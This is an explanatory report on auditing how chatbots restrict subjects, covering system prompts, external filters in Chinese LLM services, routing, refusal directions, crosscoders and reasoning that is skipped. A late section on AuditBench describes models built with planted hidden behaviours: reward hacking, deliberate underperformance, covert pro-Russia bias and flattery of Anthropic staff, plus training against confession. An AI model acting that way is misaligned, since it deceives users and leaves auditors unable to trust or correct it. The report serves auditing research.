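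If a chatbot's system prompt and weights are both public, outsiders can run the model with that prompt and compare many of its replies with those from the hosted service. A consistent difference would suggest that the company runs another version of the model, adds text it has not published, or uses an external filter. If only the prompt is public, outsiders can try to get the chatbot to repeat its instructions and compare them with the published version, but the chatbot may invent or omit lines.

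A prompt is also hard to monitor because it is easy to change. Grok's May episode lasted only a few hours, so an audit the day before would have missed it. A public record of changes would help if the company recorded every change and the published text matched what the product uses.

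## What do external filters and routing between models restrict?

A system prompt is part of the model's input, so an auditor who has its text can measure how it changes the activations. An external filter is a separate program that can block the user's message or the model's reply without changing the model's weights. If it blocks the message, the model never processes the question. If it blocks the reply, the model has already answered, and its activations are those of a prompt it answers normally.

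### One question in five chatbots

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied where such blocks occur. In March 2025, they put 80 questions to Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. They asked each question five times in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They also recorded the data each service sent to the browser, which sometimes differed from what the user saw.

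One of the questions was "Who is the leader of China?" A message like this can pass through up to five stages:

1. **Input check.** The service checks the message before doing anything else. Kimi blocked the question here in Simplified Chinese, but not in Traditional Chinese.
2. **Search.** The service may look for relevant web pages. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes stopped after the search, before sending any of an answer.
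3. **Model.** The model writes its reply, which may itself be a refusal or a one-sided answer.
4. **Output check.** The service checks the reply as the model writes it. DeepSeek blocked its reply to this question at least four times out of five in each language, apparently because the reply named Xi Jinping.
5. **Replacement.** The service removes the reply and shows something else. In one test, Qwen sent the browser a complete answer naming Xi, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content.

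The five services differed greatly in how much they blocked. The table counts each question separately in each language, for a total of 240.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | Output (79% of its blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | Input (89%) |

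Doubao's low figure doesn't show that it is the least restricted, because a count of blocks misses trained restrictions. Ablove and colleagues also recorded 11 replies in which Doubao's model itself declined to answer, and they did not count these as blocks. An audit of the weights would miss the filters instead.

In DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao, any question blocked at the input stage was blocked there all five times it was asked. Output blocks were much less consistent. Of the 349 questions with any output block, only 29 had one every time. A consistent filter could produce this pattern, because the model words its reply differently each time. Suppose a filter always blocks replies that contain a certain name, and the model mentions that name in 60 per cent of its replies to some question. The service would block all five replies only 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08), but would block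 at least one 99 per cent of the time. An auditor who asked the question once would have a 40 per cent chance of seeing no block.

The filters also affected users outside China. Ablove and colleagues tested the services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found no differences in how the blocking worked. The companies apparently applied their filters more widely than China's Interim Measures require.

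### Qwen's "data-inspection-failed" error

Qwen labelled its blocks more clearly than some of the other services. Its server returned the error code "data-inspection-failed", with the stage given as "input" when it rejected a message and "output" when it stopped a reply already in progress. Such errors may be why Frank could not score several hosted Qwen models. An auditor who discards them as technical faults will leave some of the most sensitive questions out of the audit.

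Qwen's input filter blocked more questions in English than in Chinese. It blocked two of the three English questions about disputed sovereignty, although both usually received full answers in Chinese. Separate lists of forbidden terms for each language would explain this, but Ablove and colleagues could not inspect the filter. A comparison of languages through the hosted service would reflect the filter as well as the model. On these two questions, Qwen would look more restricted in English, but in Frank's tests of downloaded Qwen models, the most heavily slanted answers were in Chinese.

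Other services gave fewer clues. Baidu-Chat sometimes cut off the displayed answer after a word or two without an error message, which a user could mistake for a slow connection. Doubao ended blocked replies with a sentence saying it could not answer. The sentence was formatted like any other reply, but a pop-up suggesting a change of subject showed that this was not an ordinary reply.

### Inferring a filter from the reply

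Most outside observers see only the final reply. In their study of political figures, Noels and colleagues sorted refusals into three types and treated each type as evidence of where the refusal came from.

| Type | What the observer receives | Suggested source |
|---|---|---|
| Error refusal | An error message related to moderation, and no reply | A filter |
| Canned refusal | Identical refusal text in response to several different prompts | A filter that substitutes a prewritten message |
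| Generated refusal | Any other refusal, usually with varied wording | The model's own training |

Only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned errors. Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT gave canned refusals, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan occasionally did too. All the models also gave generated refusals.

An error is good evidence of a filter, but identical wording across replies is much weaker evidence. Ablove and colleagues recorded 36 identical replies in which DeepSeek's model apologised and said it was designed to be "helpful and harmless". They attributed these replies to the model because the service had sent them in full as ordinary answers. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, got the same sentence from a smaller DeepSeek model that they ran without DeepSeek's hosted service. A model can learn a fixed sentence in training, so an observer who relied on repetition could mistake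 a restriction in the weights for a filter.

Generated refusals can mislead in other ways. Some of the refusals that Noels and colleagues examined came from models that didn't recognise the person they were asked about. Their AI judge also labelled a Gemini reply about Michael Collins as a refusal, although the reply only noted that the name belongs to both an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut.

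Noels and colleagues also repeated their prompts with Gemini's default safety filters on, because Gemini app users cannot change these settings. The dataset they used contained replies collected with the filters off, except for a core filter that users cannot disable. With the defaults, Gemini refused more often and returned many more errors. It refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, so this kind of restriction is not limited to Chinese companies or Chinese politics.

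Some of the difference in refusals may come from the models rather than the filter, because Noels and colleagues list the unfiltered model as an experimental version of Gemini and the filtered one as Gemini 1.5 Pro. The increase in errors is harder to attribute to the models, because an error replaces the model's reply.

When a closed model gives an ordinary-looking refusal, an outsider usually can't tell whether it came from the weights or a filter. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between the two in closed systems "empirically opaque". That seems slightly too strong, since outsiders can learn something about a filter from error messages and adjustable settings.

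### DeepSeek's account of its own filter

DeepSeek has described the risk-control system around R1, its reasoning model. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's reply to another DeepSeek model, V3, with instructions to judge the reply against 11 safety standards. The system then uses V3's judgement to decide whether to retract the reply.

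One standard requires replies to comply with relevant local policies and laws. Another prohibits explaining how to bypass network restrictions. None mentions Tibet, Tiananmen or the Communist Party, but the rule on local policies could cover all three. DeepSeek published these standards without the keyword list, so outsiders can read the instructions to the reviewer but can't tell which conversations it reviews.

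DeepSeek's account also doesn't match everything Ablove and colleagues observed. It describes a review after the model has replied, but the service blocked some questions before the model had written anything. The researchers tested V3 and DeepSeek was describing R1, so the two may have worked differently. The description may also be incomplete.

DeepSeek tested both models with and without the filter on 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, half in Chinese and half in English. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the replies.

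| System | Unsafe replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% |

The filter made R1 much safer by this measure and accounted for roughly four-fifths of the refusals. An auditor who ran the downloaded model on these questions would have missed most of the refusals that a user of DeepSeek's own service would see. These results do not show how the filter affects political questions. The test had 28 categories, including threats to national security, but DeepSeek did not report results for that category separately.

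R1 follows a different content policy with DeepSeek's filter than without it, although the weights are identical. Many people use R1 without the filter. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, people had downloaded the model from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by the time its peer-reviewed paper appeared. DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 as a service add a similar system, but cannot enforce this. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction in the serving stack applies only to the provider's own service.

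### What remains without the filter

Naseh and colleagues report that R1 still restricts political subjects when people run it privately, without DeepSeek's filter. They collected about 10,030 English prompts, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, that R1 did not answer properly. They had excluded any prompt that at least one of three other models flagged as harmful, so general safety rules are unlikely to explain the result.

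R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step on these prompts. In 97.3 per cent of cases, it gave a formulaic answer favourable to China. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China and that reunification would certainly come. The other 2.7 per cent of replies were explicit refusals, so a count of refusals would have missed nearly all of the restricted answers.

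The missing reasoning is a useful clue because an auditor can notice it without judging the answer's content. Its absence also fits Cyberey and Evans's finding that they needed a separate vector for suppressed reasoning in models derived from R1.

The researchers had selected every prompt in this collection because it triggered a restriction, so they also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, without selecting them by how R1 responded. R1 restricted every question on 66 of the subjects, and more than 90 per cent of the questions on 86 of them. The lowest share was two-thirds, for questions about the Great Leap Forward.

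The researchers then gave the original 10,030 prompts to DeepSeek's V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. They also gave them to six distilled models, which are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

| Model | Formulaic answers | Explicit refusals | Restricted after some reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3% | 2.7% | – |
| V3, hosted by Microsoft Azure | 12.92% | 0.48% | – |
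| Six distilled models | 0–0.07% | 0–0.02% | 0.15–0.28% |

V3's formulaic answers probably came from its weights, because Microsoft has no evident reason to add praise for China. The gap between V3 and R1 suggests that DeepSeek added much of R1's restriction during later training, although the choice of prompts somewhat exaggerates the gap.

These figures barely support Ko's claim that R1's restrictions transfer to models distilled from it. Even the most restricted distilled model gave only about 30 restricted replies to 10,030 prompts. Casademunt and colleagues' results for a distilled Llama model also give the claim little support.

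A few restricted replies in the training data can be enough to pass a restriction on to another model. Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on 1,000 reasoning examples and added 30 of R1's restricted replies about Taiwan. The model then gave restricted replies to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly fell. With only ten added examples, it gave restricted answers 98.5 per cent of the time when the examples were explicit refusals and 82 per cent when they were R1's usual replies. The low rates therefore probably mean that DeepSeek's distillation data contained very few restricted replies, whether by choice or because it focused on other subjects.

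An auditor with R1's weights could find the formulaic answers but not the filter. Someone using only DeepSeek's app might see a block without learning what the model would have said. Ablove and colleagues note that open-weight versions lack the blocks they found, but they did not ask local copies their 80 questions. Asking the app and a local copy the same questions, with the same model version and system prompt and with search turned off, would give a better estimate of what the filter adds.

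### Sending a question to another model

A company can also restrict a subject by sending messages about it to a different model. Many products use several models, and a program called a router selects which one replies. Companies often use routing to save money or time, but the selection can also depend on the subject. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. OpenAI said the aim was to give these users more careful help, so routing by subject is not necessarily meant to withhold information.

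Routing is harder to detect than a block because the user receives an ordinary reply. If the second model refuses, its refusal will look like any other generated refusal. An observer using the categories of Noels and colleagues would correctly attribute it to a model's training, but might identify the wrong model.

Suppose a company uses two open-weight models to answer questions about illegal drugs. Model A gives detailed answers to 95 per cent of them, and Model B gives detailed answers to 10 per cent. If the router sends a share f of these questions to Model B, the share that receives a detailed answer is

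detailed answers = (1 − f) × 0.95 + f × 0.10

If the router sends no questions to Model B, the product gives detailed answers to 95 per cent of them. If it sends 80 per cent to Model B, the figure falls to 27 per cent. An auditor could examine both models thoroughly and still not know what share the router sends to Model B. A company could also apply different content policies to different customers without changing either model's weights, for instance by sending a verified doctor's questions to Model A and everyone else's to Model B.

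### Filters that anyone can download

Some developers have released the weights of filter models, so outsiders can inspect part of this layer. Meta's Llama Guard sorts messages and replies into published hazard categories such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard includes a category for politically sensitive topics and can label a text safe, controversial or unsafe. An auditor can run a list of questions through either model and record which ones it flags, without looking for a refusal direction.

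An auditor can learn less about any particular policy from OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, because the operator writes the rules and supplies them with the text to be checked. Two companies could use identical weights to enforce opposite rules, so an auditor would need the operator's rules, as with a system prompt. DeepSeek's arrangement is similar, since V3's weights and the review instructions are public but the keyword list is not.

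Even with fixed categories, a downloaded filter shows only what a product could block. Alibaba's release of Qwen3Guard doesn't mean that the Qwen app uses it. If the app does, Alibaba still has to decide whether a "controversial" label should block a reply, add a warning or do nothing, and that decision is not in the filter's weights.

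## Can other ways of examining the weights find what the refusal direction misses?

A filter or router in a hosted product leaves nothing in the downloaded weights, so no method of examining them will find it. But post-training that teaches a model to slant its answers must change its weights, and when the model gives a slanted answer, something in its activations must make that answer more likely than a plain one. The model can therefore carry a trace of the restriction even if it has no refusal direction for the subject.

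An auditor using difference-in-means to find that trace would first have to recognise which answers are slanted. Several newer methods try to avoid or shorten that step.

### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

One approach compares the model with a second one. The auditor can't subtract one model's activations from the other's, because each model arranges them differently. For example, the 300th number in Llama's list is unrelated to the 300th number in Qwen's. A crosscoder avoids this problem by describing both models' activations with a shared dictionary of features. A feature is a recurring pattern, such as legal language about deadlines, with its own direction in each model.

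In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained on output from its R1 model.

1. They ran both models on the same text, half of it from web pages and half from chatbot conversations, and recorded 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers. The models split text into tokens differently ("1989" may be one token in one model and "198" and "9" in the other), so the researchers matched stretches of text and used the last token of each.
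2. They trained the crosscoder to rebuild each activation by adding up about 200 features from a dictionary of 131,072.
3. They reserved 5 per cent of the dictionary, or 6,554 features, for each model. The other 90 per cent were shared.
4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 read the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly, described what they had in common, and flagged features that might concern harm, bias or censorship.
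5. The researchers tested promising features by activation steering with each feature's vector.

In symbols, the crosscoder approximates the two models' activations on the same piece of text as

Llama activation ≈ Σ fᵢ aᵢ (Llama-only and shared features)

Qwen activation ≈ Σ fᵢ bᵢ (Qwen-only and shared features)

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i on that text, and aᵢ and bᵢ are its vectors in the two models.

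The third step, reserving features for one model, is new. A standard crosscoder reserves none, so after training the researcher looks for features whose vector is much longer in one model than in the other. But training favours features that help to rebuild both models' activations, so it tends to produce shared ones. Among the 500 features most skewed towards Llama in a standard crosscoder, the typical Llama vector was only about eight times as long as its Qwen counterpart. When a feature is reserved for one model, the other model's vector for it is set to exactly zero.

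### Features for national narratives

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party among those reserved for Qwen. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Steering towards the feature made Qwen write propaganda, and steering away from it produced a more truthful answer. They also found narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and the accusation that China uses loans as a "debt trap". Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and steering towards it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. With the standard crosscoder, they found only one broad version of the Party feature, which was also less specific to Qwen.

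Claude Opus 4.1 rated replies to 30 prompts for each of the two main features. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size, because AI judges of political slant disagree considerably with people.

Qwen refused the Tiananmen question, so a count of refusals would have caught that restriction, which makes the example less useful to an auditor looking for restrictions without refusals. The narrower features are more relevant, but the researchers mainly showed that steering towards them makes Qwen bring up official narratives in reply to a generic prompt. When they steered Qwen towards the main feature on questions about other countries, it brought up the Party there too, so adding a feature can force content into a reply where it would never normally appear. Steering away from a feature is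 a better test of whether it affects ordinary answers.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the protected work. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features, but they had not expected this one. That makes it their best evidence that a crosscoder can find a restriction nobody had thought to look for, although this restriction does work by refusal.

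They also found a Party feature in the DeepSeek model and count this as a replication in a separate model. The replication is only partial, because the DeepSeek model started out as Qwen3-8B and may have inherited the feature from Alibaba's training.

### False alarms and shared restrictions

Most of the features that the method assigns to one model don't reflect any important difference in behaviour. For example, one feature that appeared highly specific to Llama concerned floating islands, and when the researchers strengthened it, Llama claimed to be a floating island resort.

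To see how often reserving features leads to false alarms, Jiralerspong and Bricken made artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The new crosscoder found more of those 102 than the standard one, especially when its dictionary was too small to hold every concept. But it usually also assigned more features to one model by mistake. Some of these represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept. The researchers consider this a good trade for a safety audit, because an auditor can test and reject a false alarm but can't test a feature the method never found.

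The trade is worthwhile only if the auditor can run the tests. Suppose that 20 of Qwen's 6,554 reserved features reflect restrictions, and that the labelling model flags 90 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the rest. The auditor then has 18 real leads and about 327 false ones, so only about one in 19 flagged features reflects a restriction. Testing all 345 on 30 prompts each would take about 10,000 replies, which is feasible for an eight-billion-parameter model. These rates are invented, and the flagging could fail, because the labelling model may label a feature that makes answers slightly kinder to a government as harmless.

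The results also vary from one training run to the next. The main Party feature appeared in all five crosscoders that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama and Qwen, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four and the narrower Chinese features in only two or three. If a single run has a 50 per cent chance of finding a feature, three runs will all miss it one time in eight. Each run needs about a day of training on one high-end processor, after another day on three processors to collect the activations. Labelling the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude for each pair of models, which probably cost more than the computing.

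More training runs would not reveal a restriction that both models share. If the researchers had compared Qwen3-8B with the DeepSeek model, the Party feature would probably have been among the roughly 118,000 shared features, where nothing would distinguish it from features for grammar or geography. Similarly, comparing two American models might not reveal a tendency to favour American official accounts. The auditor needs a comparison model without the restriction, and may not know in advance which models qualify. Counting the facts that most models mention has the same weakness, as the study of political figures by Noels and colleagues showed.

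The chat model's base model would often be the best comparison, but Jiralerspong and Bricken's method worked poorly in preliminary tests comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions. They also make no claim about whether a feature came from deliberate training or from the data.

If a model never learned about an event, the gap might appear as a feature that only the comparison model has. For example, a feature for conflicts with Native Americans was reserved for Llama, which means that Qwen has no matching direction. Qwen may still represent the concept in a different way, so this doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge. Steering along this feature also had no consistent effect.

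### Reasoning models that skip their reasoning

An auditor can also look for the skipped reasoning that Naseh and colleagues noticed in R1. Cyberey and Evans started with a more precise way of measuring refusal, then measured skipped reasoning in the smaller models that DeepSeek derived from R1.

They gave each prompt a score from −1 for full compliance to 1 for full refusal, rather than sorting prompts into refused and answered. The scores were based on stock phrases in several possible openings of the reply. Prompts with stronger scores counted for more in the average, and uncertain ones served as the zero point. Without steering, eight chat models refused a standard set of harmful requests with an average probability of 66 to 97 per cent. Steering against the resulting "refusal-compliance" vector lowered that to between 2 and 16 per cent. Steering towards it raised refusals of ordinary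 harmless requests from at most 3 per cent to between 47 and 100 per cent.

Projections onto the vector also correlated with the refusal scores, so an auditor could use them to estimate how close a model comes to refusing. But the researchers computed the vector from harmful and harmless instructions and scored replies by checking for stock phrases, so this finer measure of refusal would still miss a deflection or a fluent one-sided answer.

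Cyberey and Evans then studied the reasoning models, which on some prompts wrote nothing between the two markers that enclose their reasoning and went straight to the answer. They call this "thought suppression". They tested three distilled Qwen models on 1,455 prompts that other people had compiled as likely to be objectionable to the Chinese Communist Party. The last column of the table is the second column minus the share of prompts where the model both skipped its reasoning and used a refusal phrase.

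| Model size | Refusal phrase in answer | Reasoning skipped | Skipped without a refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25.0% | 59.8% | 35.0% |
| 7 billion | 32.4% | 75.3% | 43.8% |
| 32 billion | 43.6% | 74.8% | 33.2% |

The models skipped their reasoning on at most 5.1 per cent of harmful prompts and 3 per cent of harmless ones, so skipping is fairly specific to political subjects. They also skipped it on nearly all the political prompts they refused. The paper's text puts the share of sensitive prompts that led to a skip without a refusal phrase at more than 44 per cent, but its table gives 33 to 44 per cent.

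An auditor who counted only refusals would have missed a third or more of the sensitive prompts in each model. Refused prompts often concerned controversial historical events or criticism of leaders, while prompts where the model skipped its reasoning but did not refuse tended to challenge China's claims to sovereignty. The answers to these often followed the government's position. A list of restricted topics based on refusals would therefore have included the history of the Party but might have left out Taiwan.

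These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Naseh and colleagues, who got almost no restricted replies from the distilled models. The chat template may explain the difference. DeepSeek recommends adding a line break after the marker that opens the reasoning, which forces the model to reason. Cyberey and Evans left it out, so their models could skip the reasoning. If Naseh and colleagues added the line break, they removed the behaviour before they could measure it. The prompts also differed. An auditor should record the exact template, because a single line break might determine whether the restriction appears.

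To find a direction for thought suppression, Cyberey and Evans compared the probabilities of the two possible next tokens after the opening marker, one that ends the reasoning and one that begins it. This scores every prompt without anyone having to read the answer. In the seven-billion-parameter model, projections onto the resulting vector tracked the score closely, and more closely than projections onto the refusal-compliance vector tracked refusal. Sensitive prompts had the highest projections on average.

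Steering against this vector made the model reason again, and in the researchers' examples it discussed subjects it had avoided. For instance, it listed political suppression and government censorship among the reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject. When asked about Taiwan without steering, the model upheld the official position that there is only one China. Moderate steering made it acknowledge that the question was complex, and steering three times as strong made it recognise Taiwan as an independent nation. It isn't clear which of these answers, if any, the model would have given without its restriction. The auditor can conclude that the restriction affects the answer, but can't treat a steered answer as the model's real opinion.

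The method works only on models that mark off their reasoning and sometimes skip it. A developer could also keep the restriction but remove this sign of it, by training the model to write a few lines of bland reasoning before the official answer.

### Can investigators find behaviours that researchers planted?

Nobody has a complete list of the restrictions in a real model, so it is hard to say what share of them a method finds. Researchers can instead train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask someone else to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such exercises from 2025. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was rewarded. In the other, Taylor and colleagues found that questioning the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed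 on tests.

People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some resemble the restrictions a content-policy auditor would look for, such as withholding information from users who might harm animals, expressing scepticism about specific laws on AI, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

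For each behaviour, the researchers made four models. They taught the behaviour either with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method that showed them evasive replies or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. The investigator could always chat with the model and, in most conditions, also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

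| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of an automated audit with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
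| Activation steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not need access to the weights. They repeatedly put the model in an unusual situation, using prompts from a second model. Without the second model, the same tools were useless, partly because the investigator hardly used them. It never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Casademunt and colleagues also had good results with plain-text continuation when they tried to get honest answers from Chinese models about restricted subjects.

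Tools that read or changed activations helped only with some models. On models taught the behaviour with documents and given the milder training against confession, the five tools of this kind had an average success rate of 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. On models taught with example conversations and given the same milder training, the rate was about 34 per cent with or without the tools. On models given the stronger training against confession, the tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone.

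A developer who trains a model to give the official account probably uses something closer to example conversations, so the less encouraging results are the better guide for this kind of audit. On models with conversation training and the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. But developers may not train their models to deny having a content policy, which would make the audit easier than in this test.

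Two of the planted behaviours illustrate when it helps to look at activations. With chat alone, the investigator found the scepticism about AI laws in only one of 16 runs on one version of the model. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features much as a crosscoder does but for a single model, it succeeded in eight. Features about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. With an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words, it succeeded in 14 runs, but with each of two tools that don't use activations, it succeeded in 15.

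The other behaviour was to give only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that use activations helped, but when the investigator used a helper to have the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The model invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator followed up that hint. One likely reason the activation tools didn't help is that the sparse autoencoder and the oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts triggers the behaviour, the activations may contain no sign of it, even though the restriction is still in the weights.

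Steering models towards honesty was harmful because it led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. An auditor who steers a model towards honesty and asks which subjects it avoids could get a similarly unreliable list.

The success rates probably don't carry over to real audits. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour trained in this narrowly may leave clearer traces than behaviour that arises more diffusely. They relied on one main model and a fairly small investigator, and a more capable investigator might use the tools better. The scoring was also generous, since the researchers knew the right answer and needed only one of ten guesses to match it, while a real auditor would have no known answer to check the guesses against. The study did not test a refusal direction.

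### What an auditor must have before starting

The methods differ in what they need besides the model. The table also includes the political direction that Frank computed and the methods Casademunt and colleagues used to get models to answer honestly.

| Method | Comparison model | Candidate subjects | Known true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | No | Yes | No |
| Frank's political direction | No | Yes, with matched controls | To check answers after ablation |
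| Crosscoder | Yes, without the restriction | No | To check steered answers |
| Thought suppression | No | Yes | No |
| Getting the model to answer honestly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Investigator with prompting tools | No | No | To confirm its guesses about omissions or false claims |

Crosscoders and investigators are most useful when the auditor doesn't know which subjects a developer has restricted, because they can suggest some. An auditor of Qwen might never think to ask about debt-trap diplomacy. If a crosscoder finds a feature for it, the auditor can write factual questions about Chinese lending, look up the answers independently, and compare them with Qwen's answers before and after steering away from the feature. If steering makes Qwen's answers more accurate, that is evidence that the model was withholding something. If steering only makes them more hostile to China, the auditor has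 changed the model's slant but has no evidence of withholding.

The auditor should get some of the true answers from an archive or a historian, because neither other language models' answers nor a crosscoder would reveal a fact that every available model leaves out.

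## What would an audit need besides the weights?

An auditor who has only the weights can't find a restriction in a system prompt, filter or router, and can easily misjudge one trained into the model. The auditor also needs access to the hosted product and the developer's documents. Both are less dependable than downloaded weights, because a company can change its product at any time and leave things out of its documents.

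### Which methods find which restrictions

The table rates five methods against eight ways of restricting a subject, for an auditor who has thought to test that subject and runs the downloaded model without the operator's system prompt. "Detects" means the method should work if the auditor applies it well, and "may detect" means success depends on the condition given. "Cannot detect" means the restriction need not change anything the method measures.

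| Restriction | Refusal direction | Other internal methods | Local behavioural tests | Tests of the hosted product | Developer documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | Detects, if the estimate includes similar refusals | May detect, as a feature that another model lacks | Detects, because refusals are easy to recognise | Detects, but can't show the source | May detect, if the policy names the subject |
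| Deflection | May detect, if the model represents it much like refusal | May detect, if the auditor can group the deflected prompts | May detect, but people often disagree about evasion | May detect, with the same difficulty | May detect, if the policy prescribes it |
| One-sided answer | Cannot detect, because the model answers | May detect, with a comparison model that lacks the slant | May detect, with independent evidence of what is true | May detect, with the same evidence | May detect, unless the slant is an unplanned side effect |
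| Omission | Cannot detect, because the model answers | May detect, if steering brings out the missing fact | May detect, with a list of expected facts | May detect, but a web search can add or remove facts | May detect, if the policy names the fact |
| Untaught material | Cannot detect, because the model has nothing to hold back | May detect, but a missing feature is weak evidence | May detect, if recall fails but the model can use a document | May detect, unless a web search fills the gap | Detects, if they list the data the developer removed |
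| System prompt | Cannot detect, because the auditor runs the model without it | Cannot detect, for the same reason | Cannot detect, for the same reason | May detect, by comparison with a local copy | Detects, if the text is complete and current |
| External filter | Cannot detect, because it runs outside the model | Cannot detect, for the same reason | Cannot detect, for the same reason | Detects, if the service returns a clear error | Detects, if they include the rules and any keyword list |
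| Routing | Cannot detect, because it happens before the model runs | Cannot detect, for the same reason | Cannot detect, for the same reason | May detect, if the models reply differently enough | Detects, if they include the routing rules |

The documents column has no "cannot detect", but its ratings depend on the developer's honesty and knowledge.

### An invented audit of 12 subjects

Suppose a company publishes its model's weights, runs a chatbot on the same model, and restricts 12 subjects. The model refuses questions about three of them, deflects questions about another three, and gives one-sided answers about two more. The company removed one subject from the training data. The chatbot's system prompt bars another, and a filter blocks the remaining two.

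The auditor tests a long list of subjects that includes all 12, and the refusal direction works perfectly. It flags the three refused subjects and also jokes about a foreign king, which the company never restricted. The model picked up that refusal from its training text, as the Oversight Board suspects may happen with Thailand. The auditor's results are then

recall = restricted subjects found / all restricted subjects = 3/12 = 25 per cent

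precision = restricted subjects found / all subjects flagged = 3/4 = 75 per cent

In a real audit, all four flags would mark actual refusals, so the auditor could not tell from the result that nine subjects are missing.

Other methods could find more. The table shows the most that each could achieve on its own.

| Method | Most it could find | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 3 | The other nine subjects |
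| Other internal methods | 8 | The untaught subject and the three restricted outside the weights |
| Local behavioural tests | 9 | The three subjects restricted outside the weights |
| Tests of the hosted product | 12 | Where each restriction comes from |
| Developer documents | 12 | Whether the product follows them |

An actual audit would probably do worse. An auditor who reads the local model's answers might recognise only two of the three deflected subjects and one of the two slanted ones. With the three refusals and the untaught subject, that makes seven correct flags. The auditor might also wrongly flag two subjects on which the model is ignorant only because little text about them exists. With the jokes about the king, that makes three wrong flags, so seven of the ten flags would be correct.

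Testing the hosted product can reveal all 12 restricted subjects because users encounter the restrictions there. The weights still help locate the restrictions. If nine subjects are restricted in both the product and the local copy, and three only in the product, those three restrictions must come from the serving stack. The documents might add no subjects, but they could show that the company removed the training data deliberately and has no rule about kings.

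### How much access do auditors get?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main levels of access:

- **Black-box access.** The auditor can send the system prompts and read its replies.
- **Grey-box access.** The auditor also sees some internal information, such as activations or the probability of each token.
- **White-box access.** The auditor has the weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model.
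- **Outside-the-box access.** The auditor can study how the developer built and deployed the system, using its documentation, code, training data or internal test results.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak on its own. A system can receive far more prompts than anyone could test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test questions can change the replies to them without fixing the underlying problem. Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying an input or output filter separately from the model.

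*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because the replies come from the system itself and show how it behaves in practice. Open-weight models are unusual in that downloading one gives white-box access to the model without giving even black-box access to the product that uses it.

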